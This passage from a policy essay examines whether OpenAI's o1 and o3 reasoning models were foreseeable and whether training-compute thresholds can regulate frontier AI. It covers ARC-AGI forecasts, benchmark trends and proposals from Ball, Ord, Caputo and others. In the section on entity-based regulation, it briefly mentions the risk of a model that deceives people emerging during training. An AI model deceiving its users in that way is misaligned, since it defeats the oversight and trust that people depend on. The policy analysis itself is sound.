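The comparison also presents pretraining and RL as alternatives, although developers use them together. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. GPT-4.5 had more pretraining but little post-training. Its scores show what a bigger pretrained model could do without reasoning training, but not what OpenAI might have achieved by applying o3's training to it.

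Pretraining has since recovered, starting with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, so it gives the correct next fragment of code a probability of about 47%, up from 40% for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz infers from the data that pretraining at OpenAI barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and that progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

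On that reading, people who said in 2024 that progress had moved away from pretraining were right about OpenAI's next year, but wrong if they expected the change to last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also supports the first point. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, but it appeared in April, too early to say much about the recovery in pretraining. Loss and capability have remained only loosely linked since then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that capability measures have not sped up as much as OpenAI's loss figures, and that researchers disagree on why.

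### Claude models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that many had used considerably less and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same statement that day and, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training.

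OpenAI left pretraining alone for o1 and improved what came after it, but Anthropic improved the pretraining of these models. 凤凰网 reports that the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more out of the same number of operations. For most of its models, Anthropic still kept the whole of training under 10^26 operations.

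The phrase "no larger pretraining" is ambiguous. In 2024 it meant that the pretrained model was about as good as before. By 2026 a company could get a much better pretrained model from a run no larger than its competitors' older ones. Only the second case shows that compute had become a poor measure of pretraining, as well as of everything that follows it.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He also noted that the statement does not specify the type of operation. Chips can perform 8-bit arithmetic considerably faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so two training runs with the same number of operations can differ a lot in cost. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore strong evidence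 that a model can be near the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, but weaker evidence that the best model of 2026 was trained with less than that.

According to 凤凰网's summary, Kaplan argues that a developer whose research keeps getting more productive might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26 operations. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Much of that work happens outside the final training run, so a company could report a modest total for its newest model after using far more compute to work out how to train it.

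## Whether the jump was unforeseen

The premise that nobody foresaw o1 and o3 is hard to check because "unforeseen" can mean several things. It can mean that people didn't expect the method, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, or that they expected it to work years later or to bring a smaller improvement. It can also mean that even a well-informed forecaster couldn't have predicted the result.

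Each policy conclusion needs a different kind of surprise:

| Conclusion | What must have been unforeseen |
| --- | --- |
| Pass safety laws now | The date or the size of the jump, at least to governments |
| Abandon training-compute thresholds | Nothing |
| Regulate companies instead of models | The method, and probably the next method too |
| Tighten chip export controls | Nothing |
| Make developers disclose more | Something the developer already knew |

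The case for passing laws now holds even if the jump was predictable in principle, as long as the warning was shorter than the time a government takes to act. SB 1047, for example, would have required outside audits only from 2026. If such jumps were completely unpredictable, lawmakers would have a harder job, since nobody can write specific safeguards against an ability they cannot anticipate, though general duties to test models and report the results would still make sense.

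### Forecasts of the ARC-AGI-1 score

Bengio recalled that he and many other experts had thought the ARC-AGI-1 result out of reach, but he gave no odds or dates. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on the day of the announcement, Chollet similarly called o3's score a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. Both men were well placed to judge, but forecasts made before the result are better evidence.

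The forecasting website Metaculus asked about this test in *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*. The median answer was July 2026, and forecasters gave only a one-in-four chance of a date before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, about eighteen months before the median. Only four people took part, so this is not strong evidence that the date was a surprise.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more optimistic. In mid-December 2024, days before the o3 announcement, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%. To win that prize, a system had to score 85% on the private puzzles, and the rules excluded closed models such as OpenAI's. Traders presumably thought it even more likely that some system, at any cost, would reach 85% by the same date, although few of them can have expected it that week.

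The most informative forecast came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), he had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the worked examples, and chose his answers by majority vote. He got 50% on a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, compared with a previous record of 34% on a similarly difficult set.

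Greenblatt then imagined three top engineers with a year, $10 million of compute and permission to train GPT-4o further, including with RL. He gave them a 70% chance of beating a typical person on the public evaluation puzzles for less than $100 per puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. He guessed that a typical person would score around 70%. *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (2025) cites a later measurement of the average, 60%.

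OpenAI did something close to this, since most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from post-training. It probably used more people and money than Greenblatt had imagined. Six months after his post, o3-preview scored 82.8% on those puzzles with six attempts each. ARC Prize's latest estimate puts the cost well within his limit, though the March 2025 estimate exceeded it. The model passed 85% only in the far more expensive run. His odds hold up well against that result, and he published them three months before o1-preview came out.

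A second market, Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, allowed closed models but set a cost limit. Its option for 2024 resolved "no" because only o3's expensive run had passed 85%, while the cheaper run scored 83%. One trader responded to the cheaper run's score with "So close" and regretted trading before reading the detailed rules.

The score came early, but it was possible to forecast. Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 found that forecasters had overestimated progress on at least one test. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores, so how much o3 surprised a government would have depended partly on which experts it had asked.

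Greenblatt addressed people who opposed bills like SB 1047 because they thought language models would not keep improving with scale, and named Mike Knoop, who ran ARC Prize with Chollet, as an example. He wrote that if that was their reason, it mattered a great deal whether they were right about scaling.

### The record o3 had to beat

The jump was shocking partly because Chollet compared o3 with GPT-4o, which scored 5% when it answered the puzzles directly. But by December 2024, people had built much better systems around ordinary commercial models. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* lists verified scores of 47.5% for a team from MIT and Cornell and 53.6% for Jeremy Berman, a company founder. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman says Greenblatt's post prompted him to see how much further an existing model could go.

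The record on this leaderboard had risen from Greenblatt's 43% to 53.6% in about half a year. o3-preview's cheaper run raised it by another 22 points, which would have taken about a year at that pace. That is a large jump, but much smaller than the jump from 5%.

Others were surprised because, by late 2024, they thought AI progress had stalled. In *What happened with AI in 2024?*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours cited o3 mainly as evidence against this view, calling the model a "large leap forward". o3 does show that progress had not stopped, but this alone does not make it a break from the trend of earlier years.

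### Who expected the method

The idea that a model might do better with more computation per answer predated September 2024. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a programming system, generated up to a million candidate programs for one problem. In June 2024, Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs raised his score on ARC-AGI-1 by about three points. Heim and Koessler had also thought that pretraining might become less important, though they expected no sudden change.

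ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published the day after o1-preview came out, noted that OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute looked very much like Greenblatt's. But ARC Prize expected models like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need new reasoning. o1-preview scored only 18% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize calculated that brute-force search would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the test.

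Three months later, o3-preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. ARC Prize had understood that accuracy rises with test-time compute, but it had underestimated how much more accurate further training would make each attempt. This is probably the best documented case of surprise about o3, because ARC Prize knew the test well and had written down its expectations beforehand.

Dean Ball claimed more foresight. In *An Extraordinary Alien*, written the week after o1-preview's release, he argued that compute thresholds would probably fail and added, "This was predictable; I even predicted it!" He had predicted their failure in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay apparently from April 2024, but for different reasons. He argued there that developers try to use less compute because it is a cost, and that chips keep getting cheaper. One of his examples was an open model from Cohere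 that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The essay does not mention reasoning models or test-time compute.

Ball had thus foreseen that the rules were weak, but not what would expose the weakness. The case against thresholds does not depend on anyone having been surprised, and it is stronger if the problem was obvious beforehand.

His September predictions were partly right. He expected a Chinese company to produce a similar model within a few months, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. He also expected GPT-5 to arrive within months and be much larger than GPT-4. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Mowshowitz judged that its pretraining had barely changed.

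Official advice gave governments little guidance on whether to expect a jump. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version of Bengio's report, came out in May, four months before o1-preview. Its 75 experts found "no consensus on how to predict future progress". Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. That range was wide enough to include o3, so the experts were not wrong, but a minister could not have learned from it whether to prepare for a jump that year. Ministers could still have learned that they could not rely on a slowdown, which is most of what someone making the capability-surprise argument has to show.

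### Whether the gains broke a trend

A single test is a poor way to find a break in a trend, because scores barely move while a test is far too hard and then rise quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by combining 38 tests and 179 models on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a test is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that equals one half when C and D are the same. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores.

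If α is 1, a model three units below the test's difficulty scores about 5%. It scores 27% at one unit below, 73% at one unit above, and 95% at three units above. Each step is two units of capability, but the middle step adds 46 points and the others add 22 each.

As a rough illustration, the same curve applied to ARC-AGI-1 puts the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o1's 32% at about 2.2 units, and the rise from o1 to o3-preview's 75.7% at about 1.9. By this measure, the o3-preview gain, which people called a breakthrough, was slightly smaller than the one before it. It still came very fast, and OpenAI's training on ARC puzzles probably accounts for some of it.

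Epoch AI uses the approach of Ho and colleagues for its Epoch Capabilities Index, of which Anthropic has its own version. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024. The table compares Epoch AI's scores with what that pace would have produced, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024:

| Model | Date | Index score | Expected at 8 points a year | Months ahead |
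| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 131.8 | 7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 133.9 | 13 |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.6 | 16 |

By this calculation o1 arrived about a year early. The released o3 then gained 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch finds for reasoning models as a group. o1 broke the old trend and o3 continued the new one, although Bengio's note to governments was about o3. (The index covers the released o3, not o3-preview.)

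The starting point affects these gaps, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Ho and colleagues describe the break more mildly. They extended the trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst date for a forecaster, and found that it would have "slightly underestimated" the following year's progress. An error of a year is long enough for a legislature to miss a session in which it could have acted, though it may look slight on a chart of several years' progress.

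It is less clear when the acceleration began. Ho and colleagues used a computer to locate the bend in the trend and found it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Progress after that date was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI also dates the change on its index to April, but it dates a smaller acceleration in METR's measure, the length of computer tasks that models can complete, to October.

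If progress sped up in April, reasoning models cannot have started it. But the method may have placed the bend too early. Two connected straight lines cannot show a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start before the jump to fit the scores after it. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. This version fitted best on the three measures that had accelerated, and showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data do not prove that the change was abrupt.

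Those three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

GPT-4 may have been a greater outlier than o1. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, while o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Competitors caught up with o1 quickly, which suggests that its method was within reach of several companies.

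### What OpenAI knew before the public

A disclosure rule could prevent governments from being surprised by something a laboratory has known for months. But if the model also surprises the laboratory, the laboratory has nothing to disclose in advance.

OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and could measure their progress during training, so its staff probably knew for some time that the method was promising. METR received o1-preview 17 days before release, and OpenAI indicated it had given the US AI Safety Institute early access too. A law could have extended this notice from days to months by requiring a developer to tell the government privately when a new training method produced large gains.

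OpenAI had much less left to reveal after September. It had published the full o1's scores almost three months before releasing the model, and its researchers were open about their plans. Ball's essay quotes Max Schwarzer, who wrote that future models would be "much, much smarter than the ones we're giving access to today", and Noam Brown, who wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. Anyone who read those posts could have expected a stronger successor, but could not have predicted its score or release date.

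Greenblatt's post argued that ARC Prize should allow more computation per puzzle because an approach that costs ten times as much as human labor today will probably cost far less in a few years. Expensive test runs therefore give advance warning of what models may soon do for less money. The o3-preview runs did so four months before OpenAI released a far cheaper, though lower-scoring, o3. Requiring developers to report their results at several levels of test-time compute would also give governments this warning routinely.

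Governments could not have learned from a reporting rule how far the improvement would go, because OpenAI was itself still investigating the limits on scaling reinforcement learning. A developer also cannot report an ability that it has not thought to test. Better measurement during training and research on forecasting would help.

Even when a developer shares what it knows, the public may not be able to check it. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the trend in capabilities was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

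## o1 as an argument against training-compute thresholds

Critics of training-compute thresholds had to show that a developer could build one of the most capable models in the world, perhaps a dangerous one, and stay below the legal threshold. Their argument did not depend on o1 being a surprise. Dean Ball, who had doubted thresholds for months, made this case in the week after o1-preview's release. Other writers proposed ways to repair the thresholds. In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed replacing them with rules that apply to large AI companies whatever kind of model they build.

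### Ball's case, step by step

In *An Extraordinary Alien*, Ball described a first era of AI policy in which legislators wanted to address the risks of the most advanced models without burdening startups, so they used training compute as a stand-in for a model's size, and size as a stand-in for its abilities. Ball thought this approach assumed that developers could greatly improve a model only by making it bigger, and that training compute determined what a model could do. He thought o1 disproved the first assumption and complicated the second.

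His case has four steps:

1. OpenAI made o1 much better by teaching it to reason, without making it larger.
2. o1-mini shows that even a fairly small model can reach the frontier.
3. Thresholds based on training compute will therefore miss models that matter.
4. A model's danger now depends partly on test-time compute, and a government could police that only by monitoring how everyone uses AI.

Ball concluded that regulating models in advance might not work at all. He preferred rules about what people do with AI, along with technical standards, clearer liability and other ways of making society more robust.

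The claim that OpenAI improved o1 without making it larger has held up well, since the pretraining figures OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that GPT-4o and o1 share a pretrained model. In 2024, however, Ball was guessing about the models' compute and called this "my suspicion". He wrote that he would be surprised if o1-preview or o1-mini had crossed the threshold in Biden's order, SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act.

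He may have been wrong about the EU, whose threshold is a tenth of the other two. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite a Microsoft research paper that puts o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at 100 billion, though they warn that the figures could be mistaken. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training data. If OpenAI pretrained both models on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, o1-preview took 2.7 × 10^25 operations and o1-mini 9 × 10^24, before any RL. Both totals are below the other two thresholds of 10^26, but o1-preview's is above the EU's 10^25. The totals would be lower if the models use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models do.

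Ball inferred from o1-mini's speed that it was a small model. It wrote simple iPhone apps for him in under a minute, for pennies, and it beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama model on the AIME. He called o1-mini the clearest sign so far that the initial approach to regulating frontier models was "woefully misguided". But the AIME tests only mathematics, and Ball reported that o1-mini and o1-preview both did worse than GPT-4o on many ordinary prompts. OpenAI gave o1-mini the same medium rating for CBRN weapons as o1-preview, which would have been better evidence because thresholds are meant to find dangerous models.

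Ball also could not tell whether OpenAI had trained o1-mini separately or distilled it, that is, trained it to imitate a larger model. The difference matters for regulation because some of a distilled model's ability comes from the compute used to train the larger model, and a regulator who already supervised the larger model would have some warning of what the small one could do. Regulators would find it much harder to anticipate a small model that reached the frontier independently.

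Ball overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI had improved the models "without simply throwing more training compute at them". OpenAI's announcement included a chart showing that accuracy rose with the compute used for RL, which is training compute on a plain reading of the EU's rules. Ball also expected companies to apply o1's method to much larger models next and reach another level of capability, a forecast that makes sense only if training compute still matters.

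Ball's point about surveillance is a strong argument against limiting test-time compute. To enforce a limit, a government would need developers or cloud companies to watch their customers, and he warned that this would lead people to hide much of their AI use. But a law can take test-time compute into account without monitoring anyone, by requiring developers to test a model with a large compute budget before releasing it. Such tests cost more, and a customer might later use more compute than the developer did. If the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it, the developer would never find out.

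### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ball returned to the subject shortly after the veto, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was more generous this time, calling the threshold in Biden's order a "plausible first draft" because its basic purpose was to get four big companies to talk to the federal government about their plans. But he objected to using thresholds for rules that impose costs on developers or that have to last.

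Ball argued that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and smaller companies every year. Legislators can raise the threshold to exempt those companies. But developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so abilities that once required a large model soon appear in small ones. Ball wrote that within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion, on key benchmarks. That is a reason to lower the threshold, so a regulator cannot address both trends by changing it. Heim and Koessler had described the same two pressures before o1 came out.

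SB 1047's second condition, a training cost of more than $100 million, would have kept small companies out of the law, but it would also have exempted steadily more capable models as compute got cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so by late 2026 the same sum would buy nearly 3 × 10^26.

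Ball's other worry was decentralized training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several data centers. The Commerce Department had proposed that data centers verify the identity of customers who train large models, and Ball expected the department to define those customers by a compute threshold. A developer could avoid the check by splitting a run into pieces small enough to stay below the threshold at each data center. Splitting a run would not change its total compute, which is what counts under a rule for models, though it would make the total easier for a dishonest developer to hide.

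### The defense of thresholds as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, defends the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler had proposed, in which a compute threshold determines which models are tested and the test results determine the restrictions. The system is meant to catch abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. A regulator could set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected of GPT-5, then raise it if the new models proved harmless.

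The defense of compute thresholds is most persuasive when it compares them with the alternatives. Newsom wanted the state to evaluate the actual risks of AI systems, which requires testing those systems. Without a filter to decide which models need testing, every developer would have to run slow, expensive tests on every new model, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Transformer considers other filters, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, and finds them less closely related to performance than compute is. Regulators also cannot measure many of them until a model is in use.

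Heim and Koessler's general principle for designing such a system is that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. EU law partly follows this principle by letting a provider whose model crosses the threshold try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks.

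The two-stage system deals well with the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the regulator can test a harmless model and leave it alone. It does little to address the objection based on o1, which is about dangerous models below the threshold, because those models never reach the second stage and nobody has to test them.

Transformer recognizes this and suggests counting RL compute, or even test-time compute, toward the threshold. It also suggests covering any model whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047 did, but concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". The second approach is also circular, because a developer would have to test a small model to find out whether it was required to test it.

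Transformer's example also looks weaker now. It relied on the leading language models consistently being those trained with the most compute, but a few months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which scores below o1 on Anthropic's capability index. If Mowshowitz is right that pretraining at OpenAI barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, then GPT-5 could have fallen below a threshold set between GPT-4's compute and the compute expected for GPT-5, depending on how much RL OpenAI used and whether the law counted it.

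Heim and Koessler had partly foreseen this, suggesting that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower as a buffer against future improvements in post-training. But they thought post-training was unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" of scaling. o1's gain was worth roughly one and a half pretraining steps like GPT-4.5's, so reasoning training skipped perhaps one generation. A tenfold buffer would have lowered the American threshold to the European one. On the rough estimate above, that might have been enough to cover o1-preview, but not o1-mini.

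### Attempts to bring test-time compute into the rules

DeepSeek's R1 is a better example for the critics than o1, because DeepSeek published enough to estimate R1's training compute well. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts it at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a third of the EU's threshold and 3.5% of the American one, yet R1 matched o1's reported performance.

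Toby Ord's February 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a law that would apply to any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also apply above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if the developer had trained the model to benefit from heavy test-time compute. This would cover DeepSeek's R1 but not the ordinary chatbot DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model.

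Ord acknowledged that this makes the law more complicated and blurs a clear line. The low cost of reaching the lower threshold is probably a bigger problem. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, which many startups can afford. Nearly all the leading companies adopted reasoning training within a year, so the lower threshold would soon have become the main one, and the law would no longer have spared small developers.

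He also considered adding the compute that customers use to the total, but saw serious problems with this. Current thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas the new one would depend on how each person used a model, so the same model would be regulated for one customer and unregulated for another.

Ord's February essay described reasoning models as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. Eight months later he was less pessimistic, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that they "complicate" it. He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable ones will probably still be those that use a great deal of compute.

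Ord also pointed out a problem that counting compute better would not fix. The EU's oversight applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could use RL to greatly improve a model for its own use, and cross the threshold, without having to tell anyone outside. He thought this might be a reason to regulate companies instead of models.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what would happen if larger pretraining runs stopped improving models altogether. The leading companies would stall at a "pretraining frontier", the best that scale alone can achieve, and demand for chips would fall. Many more companies could then afford to catch up, and regulators used to watching a handful of developers would have too many to follow.

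Caputo read the EU's threshold as counting mainly pretraining compute, and thought its wording would have to be interpreted quite broadly to cover reasoning models. The Act's preamble also counts synthetic data and fine-tuning, which suggests that the interpretation need not be as broad as he feared. But he rightly points out that although the Commission can designate models below the threshold, its staff cannot examine every model, so in practice the threshold will determine how most models are classified.

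He went through several things that regulators could watch instead of pretraining:

| What regulators would watch | How it might work | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Developers report training on very large or sensitive datasets, or only vetted researchers get access | Developers can generate synthetic data |
| Test-time compute | Cloud companies report unusually heavy use of a model, measured against the compute that trained it | It is intrusive, and dangerous uses may not need much compute |
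| Algorithms | Governments restrict the spread of important breakthroughs | Ideas leak quickly, and secrecy holds back useful research |
| AI development in general | Developers disclose more, and governments build up their own testing | It costs more, and officials could abuse the added powers |

Caputo thought disclosure and stronger regulators were necessary in any case, and that some wider compute regulation was likely. His reporting rule for cloud companies would intrude much less than the blanket monitoring Ball feared, but it would miss people who spend heavily on a few important questions, which was Ord's main concern. The most expensive o3-preview run cost $4,560 per puzzle by the latest estimate. Training R1 and its pretrained model cost more than a thousand times as much, so a customer could buy hundreds of answers at that price without coming near a limit based on training compute.

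Caparelli Piochi avoids this problem by putting the duties on the developer. Before release, a developer would declare the most reasoning a customer can buy per request and test the model for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. For high-risk applications, it would also keep logs of the model's reasoning for auditors. Although Caparelli Piochi sharply criticizes rules based on training, the poster proposes adding all three duties to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and so would build on a law that has a training-compute threshold.

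Good evidence supports testing models with the maximum compute. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British institute that had tested o1, describes a simulated cyberattack that takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so testers may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it has only run out of compute.

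A maximum per request does not limit the total for a task, though. Caparelli Piochi points out that an AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one job, with extended reasoning each time. A developer could test every request at the declared limit and still learn little about what the agent can do. Developers also cannot enforce any limit on an open-weight model such as R1.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

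Ball had moved away from relying mainly on rules about conduct by July 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment published his paper with Ramakrishnan. He wrote it before joining the White House's science policy office. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, arise during training, where the eventual users can't detect or fix them. Rules on use can also be very burdensome. They think a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment of the platform's algorithm.

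They accept that the law often uses proxies, but argue that training compute is a bad one, with o1 as their main example. They write that OpenAI released o1 shortly after the veto of SB 1047, but o1-preview and o1-mini came out 17 days before the veto, and only the full o1 came later. The mistake does not affect their logic, but it makes o1 look like evidence that arrived too late for Newsom. Ball had published the objection before the governor decided, in a September 2024 essay that discusses the bill as pending.

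The paper also uses "training compute" in two ways. A footnote defines it as the compute used before RL and other post-training, and a threshold based on that definition cannot register o1's improvement. Elsewhere, the paper discusses post-training as a growing share of a model's "overall training compute budget". The EU's threshold uses this wider meaning, so the paper's claim that a training-compute threshold will be insensitive to advances in RL is too strong. The EU's threshold would register those advances, though RL may add more capability per operation than pretraining does.

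Their discussion of the wider meaning is more convincing, because they show how hard it is to say what belongs in the total. They ask whether a law should count:

- the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data
- stretches of training that fail and have to start again from an earlier point
- experimental techniques that bring no improvement
- the compute a model uses after release, if future models keep learning from their work
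- the compute behind an older model that helped to invent the new one's design

The answers can decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for RL, 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 10^25 on a failed stretch of training. The first three total 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold of 10^26. Counting the failed stretch raises the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that American states would answer these questions differently, that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and that regulators would spend their time auditing compute totals.

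A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid the need to calculate compute, but they see two problems with it. Experts do not agree on how to measure such abilities, and developers would have an incentive not to test for them.

Other risks have little to do with any single model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It might own one model that is good at acting independently but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Testing each model alone might not reveal anything alarming.

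They therefore propose entity-based regulation. They think AI development is much more like banking than like making medicines. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. In finance, many of the rules apply to the bank, because financial products change constantly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

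Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and argue that this group changes much more slowly than the models do.

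The proposal for entity-based regulation leaves the duties open, from basic disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. For disclosure, it has a clear practical advantage over a law that requires a report for every new model, because such a law has to define "new" even though developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its models. It would also report before any decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether or not it called the result a new model.

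### Objections to a spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond well to the objection that a company might try to evade regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They argue that courts and regulators have long experience with such tricks in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that a frontier AI firm would find it hard to pretend to be small.

They concede more to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They think an entity-based law would still be necessary, because the leading firms would pose risks of their own. For everyone else, they admit they do not have "any very good answer". They mention strict rules on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

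This is a serious weakness. R1's main training runs cost less than $6 million, not counting most of DeepSeek's research, so a company could come close to the frontier while spending far less than $1 billion on the model itself. The trigger might miss a future model like R1 for much the same reason that a compute threshold missed R1.

A spending trigger also goes out of date. According to figures Ord took from Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so work that cost $1 billion would cost about $60 million two years later. The trigger would still identify the largest developers, but it would become less useful for identifying who could build a model with a given level of danger.

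Defining research spending may be no easier than defining training compute. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad abilities comparable to those of people. A large technology company could argue for years over which of its chips, salaries and experiments served that aim. But the dispute would matter less than one over compute, because most frontier developers would probably be far above the spending threshold either way.

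### Incomplete, out of date or useless

The claim that compute thresholds are incomplete is well established. R1 performed about as well as o1 despite falling below both major thresholds, and o1-mini probably fell below them too. Heim and Koessler accepted before o1's release that some models trained with little compute could be risky, as did the newsletter Transformer afterwards.

The claim that thresholds go out of date has become much stronger since Ball made it. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including RL, as Kaplan disclosed in December. Ball and Ramakrishnan had expected the most powerful models to exceed the 2025 thresholds within a few years, so that the main problem would be covering too many models. The opposite has happened for most of Anthropic's models. backslashN, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, also sees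 a threat to proposed international agreements. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that every chip cluster big enough to exploit them would be supervised. That assumption becomes less safe as powerful models need less compute.

Training-compute thresholds may still be useful. Companies still gain from larger training runs, and the largest models of 2026 may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. A threshold that only requires companies to notify the government places little burden on them when it catches a harmless model, but it does real damage if officials treat every model below it as safe.

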